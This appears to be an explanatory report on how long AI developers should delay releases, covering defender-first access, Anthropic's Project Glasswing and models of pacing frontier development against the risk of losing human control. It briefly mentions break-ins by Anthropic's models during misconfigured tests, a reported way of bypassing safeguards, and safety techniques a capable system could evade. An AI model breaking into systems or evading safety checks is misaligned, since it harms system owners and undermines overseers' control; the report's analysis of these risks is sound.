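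As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct materially affects and with its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors may therefore act as if χ were higher than the share of harm the company would pay for. The duty doesn't specify a value for χ, though, and a company under pressure to grow could still choose a low one.

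These differences can change whether a model should be released. In the first section's starting case, another week of testing prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $10 million. Averaged over the four weeks, waiting costs the developer $82 million a week, so it will release the model. Waiting costs society $178 million a week if no rival has a similar model, $83 million if 60% of the sales go to a rival and $35 million if 90% do. Releasing is right for society only in the first of these three cases.

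If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would wait in every case, since $100 million is more than $82 million. Waiting would be a mistake for the model with no substitute, because the developer would bear the full cost of a missed finding but still ignore what its users lose while they wait.

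## How long should one model's release wait?

A developer can make a defender-first release instead of keeping a model from everybody. Selected defenders, such as software companies and network operators, get the model before the public does and use it to find and fix security flaws in their own systems while attackers still have to work with older models. Two papers from 2026 examine mathematically how long this head start should last and when it helps.

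### A race between patches and exploits

Landolt and colleagues describe a game between a developer, defenders and attackers. The developer has finished a new AI model and chooses how many weeks only the defenders will have it. Choosing zero weeks means an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

Defenders and attackers then compete over one, two or three flaws in the same software. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises the chance that the step succeeds.

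- Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch (a repair to the software), test it and ship it. Users then install the patch at a steady rate, and after nine weeks all of them have it.
- Attackers have to find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Once a patch is out, they can also work backwards from it to an exploit. With a working exploit, they can attack every week.

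A week's attack through one flaw does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and half a unit if half of the users have. The defenders' welfare is the total damage with a minus sign, less a small cost for each step they take. The developer chooses the window that maximises:

**defenders' welfare − c × weeks withheld from attackers**

Here c is the loss from one week's delay. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05, a twentieth of the harm attackers can do in a week through one unpatched flaw.

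The chances of success show why equal access can favour attackers. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in April 2026, the estimated chances are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit. Attackers therefore need 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about seven weeks. Defenders also have a 0.31 chance of finding the flaw, then 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it, and shipping takes one more week, which makes about ten weeks. The same calculation for the other models in the paper gives:

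| Model that both sides use | Average weeks until attackers have an exploit | Average weeks until defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

Landolt and colleagues argue that attackers finish first because they have fewer steps to complete. In the paper's average estimates, attackers finish first only from Opus 4.5 onwards. The jump to Mythos Preview helps attackers most because it nearly doubles the chance of writing an exploit, from 0.14 to 0.26.

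If attackers and defenders always have the same model, progress from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview barely helps defenders. Their welfare rises from −13.79 to −13.22, while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Patches come sooner, but so do exploits, and users don't install patches any faster.

Giving defenders a head start has a much larger effect. If defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers have only Opus 4.6, defenders ship a patch after about 10 weeks, while attackers need about 12 weeks to write an exploit. Welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

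With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, or 168 days. This improves welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release, before subtracting 0.05 for each week of delay. The delay subtracts 1.2 in total, so the net gain is 2.28. Keeping attackers on the older model throughout would improve welfare by 3.75, only 0.27 more, so another 24 weeks of delay, which would subtract a further 1.2, is not worthwhile.

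### How firm is the figure of 24 weeks?

The best window depends heavily on how many flaws there are. With one flaw instead of two, it is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues could not go beyond three flaws because the number of possible situations grows too quickly to compute. Mythos Preview has found thousands of flaws, and the paper doesn't show whether the best window would keep growing with more flaws or level off.

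Landolt and colleagues also estimated the chances of success rather than measuring them. They asked a panel of five simulated security experts to judge the chances from benchmark results and other published evidence. All five were GPT-5.1 with different instructions, such as to answer as a malware specialist or a compliance officer. When real experts disagree, the spread of their answers gives some indication of how uncertain they are, but five copies of one model may agree because they all make the same mistake.

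To test the effect of this uncertainty, the researchers drew 150 random sets of chances of success for each pair of successive models, using the spread of the panel's answers, with one flaw. A defender-first window of some length was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. The middle 80% of the best windows ran from 9 to 15 weeks for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and from 8 to 36 weeks for the step from GPT-4o to o4-mini. The case for some head start is therefore firmer than for any particular length, though the test varied only the chances of success.

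The nine weeks for installing a patch come from a security company's estimate that software firms take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. But if installation rises steadily from zero to 100% over nine weeks, users get the patch after four and a half weeks on average. Real systems may therefore stay exposed for longer than they do in the game.

The delay cost is the most arbitrary number. Landolt and colleagues had no public data for it, so they tried values from zero to 0.5 and reported the main result at 0.05, which they chose from the range where an intermediate window is best. As the delay cost rises, the best window shrinks in steps. The 24-week window is worse than immediate release when the delay cost exceeds 3.48/24, or 0.145, although a shorter window may still be worthwhile.

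If delay costs the developer $82 million a week, as in the previous section's example, then 0.05 implies that attackers can do $1.64 billion of damage a week through a single unpatched flaw. That would be 17% of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts at perhaps $500 billion a year, or $9.6 billion a week. The figure is less extreme if the two flaws in the game stand for a much larger number of real ones. The 24-week window breaks even with immediate release when each flaw allows about $570 million of damage a week.

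A private developer would also choose a shorter window than the game recommends, because the game's payoff counts all of the defenders' losses and the developer would count only some of them. If it counted a tenth, a delay cost of 0.05 would affect its choice as much as a delay cost of 0.5 does in the game. For that developer, 24 weeks of delay would bring a benefit of only 0.35 against a total delay cost of 1.2. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the developer's window can be too short for society and leave the remedy to later work.

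### Anthropic's early-access programme

Anthropic ran a defender-first release of Mythos Preview around the time the paper was written. It announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

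| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the programme; some partners have already had the model for several weeks | 0 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards; vetted partners get Mythos 5 with fewer | 63 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models after a US government order | 66 |
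| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 is back | 85 |
| 22 September | A 24-week window would have ended | 168 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals | 182 |

Whether Anthropic's window was shorter than the recommended 24 weeks depends on when it ended. If it ended with the release of Fable 5 in June, it lasted nine weeks plus the unannounced period before April, which is far too short. But Fable 5 blocks requests in high-risk areas such as hacking and biology, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers most of them instead. If the block works, attackers did not get the new hacking ability in June. Security professionals still had to apply for it in October, 26 weeks after the announcement, so by this measure the window was still open after more than 24 weeks.

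Landolt and colleagues' game cannot represent this, because in it the public and the attackers get the same model on the same day. Separating their access makes a long window much cheaper. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in early data, at least 95% of sessions with Fable 5 ran entirely on the new model. Anthropic could therefore withhold the hacking ability, sell the model for almost everything else, and lose only a small part of the revenue that a full delay would cost.

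Anthropic did not choose the release date using a calculation like Landolt and colleagues'. In May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this changed quickly, with the public version following less than three months after the first announcement. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its safeguards. The timing also suited Anthropic commercially, because it had filed confidentially for its stock-market listing just over a week earlier, and both reasons may have influenced the date.

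The US government then interrupted the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using the two models, and that the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A developer that plans a defender-first window may therefore not control when it ends.

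### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

A head start protects people only if defenders repair what they find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, did less well. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. That month, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the public dashboard, which listed 1,596 reported flaws, including less serious ones, and 97 known patches.

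The totals were higher after almost five months, but most of the work remained. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. At that pace, the other 23,417 would take about three and a half years to reach it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, which is still under 2% of the total.

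Some of the remaining findings may not matter. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Reporting findings late also wastes work. Anthropic reported 18 of the published flaws after they had already been patched.

Companies that repair their own code are much faster. Customers of Claude Security, which uses Anthropic's publicly available models, patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. So the best window for a bank or a browser maker could be a few weeks, while a volunteer project might need help with patching more than a longer head start. Landolt and colleagues' game supports this, because the damage depended most on the chances of writing and testing a patch. A developer that paid people to test patches might be able to release its model sooner with the same protection.

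Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do and complains that Anthropic has not released enough data for anyone to check. If he is right, attackers with public models were never far behind defenders, and the window helped defenders little. The Firefox results are evidence against this, as is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. But Mozilla kept developing Firefox while it switched models, so the tenfold difference may not all come from the model.

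### Who can get the model some other way?

Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay on the older model until the developer releases the new one. Commey drops this assumption, so in Commey's analysis withholding the new model delays only people who cannot get a substitute elsewhere.

As in the previous section, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70. To compare their access over time, Commey counts the expected years in which each group has a comparable model, with later years counting for less:

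**discounted years of access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))**

λ is the group's rate and ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. Attackers then have 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. The difference is about two months. Restriction gives attackers this kind of advantage exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders', whatever the discount rate.

That alone does not justify an early release. After a year of restriction, a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers would still lack a substitute for the model, so a release would help defenders more if the model were equally useful to both groups. But a release would also help nearly all amateur attackers, and a developer has to weigh the harm they could do against the benefit to defenders.

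Commey then compares four policies. In this paper, a public release means that anyone can download the model's weights.

| Policy | Share of 2,048 parameter settings in which it is best | Where it tends to win |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer | 18.3% | Severe misuse by amateurs, and attackers who are slow to find substitutes |
| Defender-first window, then public release | 31.3% | Fairly high misuse |
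| Immediate public release with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate misuse |
| Immediate public release with few restrictions | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for 13 uncertain inputs and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of the settings with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The benefits to people from each kind of access and the harm from a failure of the controlled system affect the ranking at least as much as how fast attackers find substitutes.

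Under Commey's central assumptions, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, because the calculation capped the window at two years and the result is close to that limit. The policy also scores only 0.045 better than immediate release with safeguards, while the gap between the best and worst policies is 0.89.

Anthropic's programme fits the second policy less well than its name suggests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both run on servers that Anthropic controls, so in Commey's terms the company never left controlled access. In June it could switch both models off within hours, which would have been impossible if it had released the weights. For hosted models, ending a window too early is easier to reverse than the paper's calculations imply.

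### Will defenders be ready in time?

A window protects a system only if its defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With repairs finishing at a rate μ per year and a window of τ years, Commey derives the chance of this:

**μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

λ is now the attackers' rate. The fraction at the front is the highest chance that any window can achieve, however long it lasts. Commey gives the example of defenders with a rate of 0.5, who need two years on average, against attackers with a rate of 4, who need three months. A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time, and an endless one would hardly do better.

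The table compares Commey's central rates with a case of slower repairs and one of faster attackers:

| Window | Central rates (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Slower repairs (μ = 0.5) | Faster attackers (λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 17% | 4% | 15% |
| 63 days | 33% | 8% | 26% |
| 168 days | 58% | 17% | 37% |
| One year | 70% | 26% | 38% |

At the central rates, lengthening the wait from nine weeks to 24 raises the chance of being ready from 33% to 58%. If attackers are fast, the same 15 weeks add only 11 percentage points. The central rate of 2.5 means defenders finish in about five months on average. That looks too optimistic for volunteer projects, judging by Anthropic's ledger, but may be too pessimistic for a large software company.

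Evidence on the attackers' rate is indirect. Commey cites a July 2026 AISI report which found that the best downloadable models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could download something comparable at about the time a 24-week window (five and a half months) ended. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to 12 months of June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Matching a model on a benchmark does not establish the ability to attack with it, and Commey treats the true rate as unknown.

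### How the best wait changes with the cost of delay

Commey's formula also shows how sensitive the best window is to the cost of delay. Suppose that being ready in time is worth B, that being late is worth nothing, and that each year of waiting costs K. An extra day is then worthwhile until the added chance of being ready, times B, falls to the cost of that day. The best window in years is:

**ln(μB/K) / (μ + λ)**

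If K is greater than μB, the best window is zero. The next table gives the result in weeks for the same three cases.

| Cost of one week's delay, as a share of B | Central rates | Slower repairs | Faster attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58 | 81 | 31 |
| 0.5% | 34 | 23 | 18 |
| 1% | 24 | 0 | 13 |
| 2% | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 4% | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the central rates, each doubling of the delay cost shortens the best window by about ten weeks. Estimating costs to within a factor of two would be good by the standards of this subject, but a developer that did so might still not know whether to wait 13 weeks or 24.

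Slow repairs justify a longer wait if delaying the release does little harm, because defenders need the time. If delay does a lot of harm, slow repairs justify no wait at all, because too few defenders would be ready to make up for that harm. Faster attackers shorten any wait, but they don't change how harmful delay must be before no wait is justified, since no attacker has found a substitute on the first day.

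If each week of waiting costs $82 million, a 24-week window is best when being ready in time is worth about $8.2 billion. If being ready in time is worth $2 billion, the best window is about two weeks. The match with Landolt and colleagues' 24 weeks is a coincidence of the chosen values, since an assumed cost largely determines the answer in both cases.

Because the rates are so uncertain, Commey advises developers to end a window when milestones are met rather than on a fixed date. The milestones could include tested patches, protection for a certain share of important systems, and help for organisations that could not otherwise ship a repair. A comparable foreign model with downloadable weights would be a reason to reconsider the window at once. But slow defenders could hold up the release indefinitely while substitutes spread, which would help attackers. Setting a latest release date would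 limit that risk.

### Does a defender-first release replace testing?

By the rule in the first section, another week of testing is worthwhile as long as p × d × H > C. A defender-first release lowers C, because some of the people who would benefit from the model get it during the wait. It also exposes those people to any flaw the tests have missed.

Early access for selected users can change the decision in the earlier example. There, another week of testing was worth $100 million to society, but waiting cost society $178 million if no rival had a similar model, so it was better to release. Suppose early access preserves half of the value lost by waiting but lets through 5% of the harm that testing would prevent. Waiting then costs society $89 million a week and the testing is worth $95 million, so it is better to wait. The developer may still prefer to release. If early users bring in half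 of the lost sales, waiting costs the developer $41 million a week and saves it from paying for only $9.5 million of harm.

The window also gives evaluators time. About 45 business days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, more than twice the EU Code's example of 20. Evaluators benefit only if they also have access and the model they test is close enough to the one the public gets. Defenders and evaluators seeking access could even compete for the same scarce computing power and staff.

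Defenders' use of a model is a poor substitute for an evaluation. A bank's security team has no reason to ask about pathogens or to check whether the model deceives people. Partners also use a version with fewer restrictions, so they don't find out whether the public version's safeguards hold. Anthropic tested those separately by red-teaming the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the concern involved a way of bypassing safeguards. Trusted partners would have been unlikely to find such a method in their nine weeks of use, because they had no reason to look for one.

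A window also doesn't reduce the danger from what a model does inside the company or at a partner. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during misconfigured tests began in April, when the early-access programme was just starting. Each new partner is also another place where someone could steal access to the model or a list of unpatched flaws. Both papers leave out such leaks. The programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need similar tools. Attackers would probably be among the users well before that many had access.

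## What would it cost to slow development until safety work catches up?

Delaying a model's release so that defenders can use it privately first does nothing about the dangers of training the next one, which its developer has usually already begun. Some people in the industry therefore want to slow development itself. The best-known call came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. He proposes three steps rather than a halt to training: independent evaluators inside each company, then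 limits on pace agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally agreements with other governments.

The benefit of an extra year depends on what safety researchers achieve in it. A slower developer also spends longer with models that may already be dangerous.

### Two kinds of danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger from a model that already exists. It builds up over time because the model gets more chances to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes.

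In the models below, the hazard is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it has not happened yet. If H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose, using invented figures, that state hazard is 0.01 a month and that all the steps together add 0.20. If development takes 18 months, the total hazard H is 0.38 and the probability of catastrophe is 32%. If it takes 36 months and nobody learns anything about safety, H rises to 0.56 and the probability to 43%. If safety researchers use the 36 months to halve both the state and step hazards throughout, H is 0.28 and the probability is 24%.

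### How long must the safety work take?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much delay it takes to keep the danger below a set limit. In this model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, they get 45%, 50% and 5%. Total computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model:

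**hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)**

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

A regulator then promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a cap, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Both promises come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The document gives 1% existential risk per company per month as an example of a cap, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

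Most of the model's other important inputs are also the group's judgements, which it offers "for the sake of example". They cover the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The group assumes that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. Other forecasts of the risk are much lower. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, though not for this period.

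Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe within one month about 94% likely. Gan's cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The minimum time follows in four steps:

- The final hazard is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to divide it by 57.
- Dividing by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
- With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
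- The regulator allows 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay.

The work fits in the available time only if safety research gets far more than its usual 5% of computing power. At 5%, each halving takes about eight months and the whole task takes 47. With all the computing power, the task still takes 17.2 months. Learning is only 2.7 times as fast because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing and that the rest has diminishing returns. The 17.2 months is also a minimum, since it leaves no computing power for developing the final model.

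The cap alone gives the public little protection. If the hazard stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan chose the cap to make a simulated developer need exactly the year of delay that a rival allows, not from an independent view of how much risk is acceptable.

### The number that decides the answer

These times depend on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. Extra time is worth little if the research done in it achieves little, just as delaying a single release is worth little if d, the chance that another week of testing finds a flaw, is low.

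Nobody has measured safety productivity. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's guess that good regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%, treating the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. This implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, but a different interpretation of the guess would give a different number.

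If research is half as productive as inferred, the minimum time doubles to 34 months and the regulator cannot keep both promises. It can keep both only if research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as inferred. With two years of delay, the upper end of Amodei's "year or two", that requirement falls to 41%. If China could catch up in six months, the requirement rises to 72%.

Disagreements about pace often depend on how productive people expect safety work to be. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, which implies high productivity. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues against treating AI risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because its size depends on the choices of developers and governments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good operations and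 moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, though he agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Evidence from today's models cannot settle this dispute, because both sides could be right about current systems and still disagree about much more capable ones.

### Learning first and developing later

Gan tests a plan that keeps both promises if safety productivity is at least 69% of the inferred value. For the first year, the developer pauses capability research and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path exactly one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research until the final model is finished.

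At the inferred productivity of safety research, the plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 2%. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the risk under the plan is 8%. Full speed would also be more dangerous at that productivity, so comparing 8% with 75% understates the plan's benefit.

Slowing development until safety work catches up would leave customers without any service for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of five years of service. The percentage is low because computing power and model quality grow so fast that most of the five-year value comes near the end. The loss is still almost 1.8 times the value customers would have received in the first two years at full speed.

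A developer could hardly finance such a plan from its sales, so governments or investors would have to pay for it. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so ten quarters without customers would cost it $100 billion even if its revenue had stopped growing. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months regardless of what the developer earns. That is a serious weakness because the plan depends on having four times as much computing power after the first year.

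Better evidence about the productivity of safety work would reduce the service lost under the plan. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the inferred value, the developer could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year service instead of 13%, and the risk would be 8%. Research that measures how much safety work reduces danger could be very valuable even if it didn't directly make any model safer.

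The plan also requires early lessons to remain useful for later models. A technique that keeps a coding assistant honest might not work on a system that can recognise and evade it. In one version with only state hazard, half of the knowledge loses its value as capability rises, and learning first then works only if safety research is more productive than Gan inferred.

What the developer does with the extra year matters more than the delay itself. Gan's papers give results for several uses of a 12-month delay, all at the inferred productivity:

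| Use of the year | Computing power for customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 45% | 75% |
| Slow capability research throughout; safety research stays at 5% | About 87% | 47% |
| Pause capability research for a year and give its share to safety research | 45% during the pause | 15% |
| Put everything into safety research for a year, then return to 5% | None for a year | 9% |
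| Put everything into safety research for a year, then all that development does not need | None for 30 months | 2% |

The pause that lets customers keep their 45% achieves most of the reduction, while a year of slower development achieves less than half of it.

### When an extra month raises the risk

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, defines the value of a month as the total hazard that a developer removes by slowing its capability research enough to finish one month later. It has two parts:

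**value of a month = hazard removed by extra safety knowledge − hazard added by longer exposure**

At the full-speed pace, the first part is 10.8 percentage points of hazard and the second is 2.6. Subtracting the second from the first gives a value of about 8.3, allowing for rounding. If full-speed development took nine months instead of 18 and carried the same total risk, each month of exposure would be more dangerous. The two parts would then be 11.0 and 6.4, and the value would fall to 4.6.

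When safety research produces no knowledge, slowing development has negative value at every pace in Gan's main example, because it only lengthens the exposure to risk. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals reserves 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. In Gan's version of this rule, capability research gets 7.7% and development takes 30 months. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

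An extra month can also come too late. For a pause, Gan calculates the value by multiplying the knowledge gained in a month by all the hazard still ahead, then subtracting the state hazard of the current model. At the start of the 18 months, this is:

**0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117**

A pause is worth a lot at the start, because the first model is not very dangerous and almost all the danger lies ahead. The value of pausing falls as development continues and turns negative after 15.9 months. By then the current model is very dangerous, and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. Pausing remains useful until month 16.7 if the developer moves its capability-research computing into safety research during the pause, but only until month 14.8 if it gives all of that computing to customers.

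These dates depend on an assumption that favours finishing quickly. Gan counts danger only until the final model is complete, reasoning that a top-level AI still under human control could help make its successors safe. If the danger continues afterwards, knowledge gained in the last months protects people for much longer, so a late pause can be worthwhile after all.

### Is it better to pause early or late?

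The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in development, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AIs can help with safety research. It criticises a constant limit on research computing because most of the time this gains comes while AIs are less capable. But in Gan's main example, an early pause is better because what is learned early protects all later models.

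Both positions are consistent with the same arithmetic. A later pause is better when its extra protection for the remaining models exceeds the protection lost in the meantime, plus any extra danger during the pause itself. Gan tested this with a 12-month pause under four sets of assumptions:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to begin | Risk if the pause begins at once | Risk at the best date |
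|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Delaying the pause helps noticeably only when later research is more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, pausing in the best month lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing at once. An early pause is also safer when nobody knows exactly how far development has progressed. Three-quarters of the danger in the example falls in the last three months, so a regulator who waited and slightly misjudged the date could miss most of the benefit.

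### Rivals who do not slow down

The commonest objection is that a developer or country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Gan's paper on competition examines this for three companies that each choose how much computing power to give capability research. An earlier finish improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed and counts only a third of the hazard it adds. It accepts another month of delay only if:

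**value of a month ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

N is the number of companies (three), and r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%). κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at a half. With these values, the threshold is about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three companies, none could gain a lead by going faster, and the threshold at which delay is worthwhile for them jointly would fall to 0.25%.

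| Arrangement | Share of computing for capability research | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption, because Gan chose κ to make competing companies pick 50%. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between competition and a common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. That share falls to 44% if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%.

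A company that slows down alone can reduce the risk, but not by much. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. The White House document that six companies signed in September 2026 doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan expects it to reduce risk only by improving safety work.

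Competition also cancels some of that improvement. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But in the model, the companies respond by speeding up, so the risk falls only to 66%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) raised the similar concern that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers are willing to take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity.

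A rule slowing American companies could not last 69 months if China needs only a year to catch up. The AI Futures Project still supports such a rule, for three main reasons. China might slow down too, out of concern for its own safety. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. And American companies protect their models so poorly against foreign governments that, if they raced ahead, China might get the most dangerous models soon after they were finished. The group estimates the present lead at four to eight months, but expects catching up to take longer because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

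The first of these replies looked weak in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese response was to call Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he supports tighter controls on chips and better protection against model theft. The security argument does not need China's cooperation, but its timing is a weakness because a company would have to improve its security faster than rivals closed the gap.

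Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but expects research to continue at the same speed. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would reduce the state hazard from public use, but it would not reduce the step hazard or the danger from models that staff use inside the company.

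### Who gives up the computing power?

Some extra safety work needs no delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. New capabilities still arrive on time if the computing power comes from customers. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge longer to grow before each advance, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free once the final model is finished.

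Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much of that freed computing power customers can use. If they end up with more than 63.5% of the total, they benefit so much from finishing early that they lose less by giving up some service now. Below 63.5%, the loss is smaller if capability research contributes as well. This threshold assumes that capability research starts with 50% of the computing power. If it starts with more than 64%, slowing it involves the smaller loss even when customers can use everything it frees. Gan estimates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending did not serve paying customers, which would put the company in this category.

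In the main example, Gan lets customers lose 11.5% of their service over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. If the developer uses the resources this frees for safety research, mostly early on, the risk falls from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. A starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point, so at this level the developer can get nearly all the benefit without giving rivals any time to catch up.

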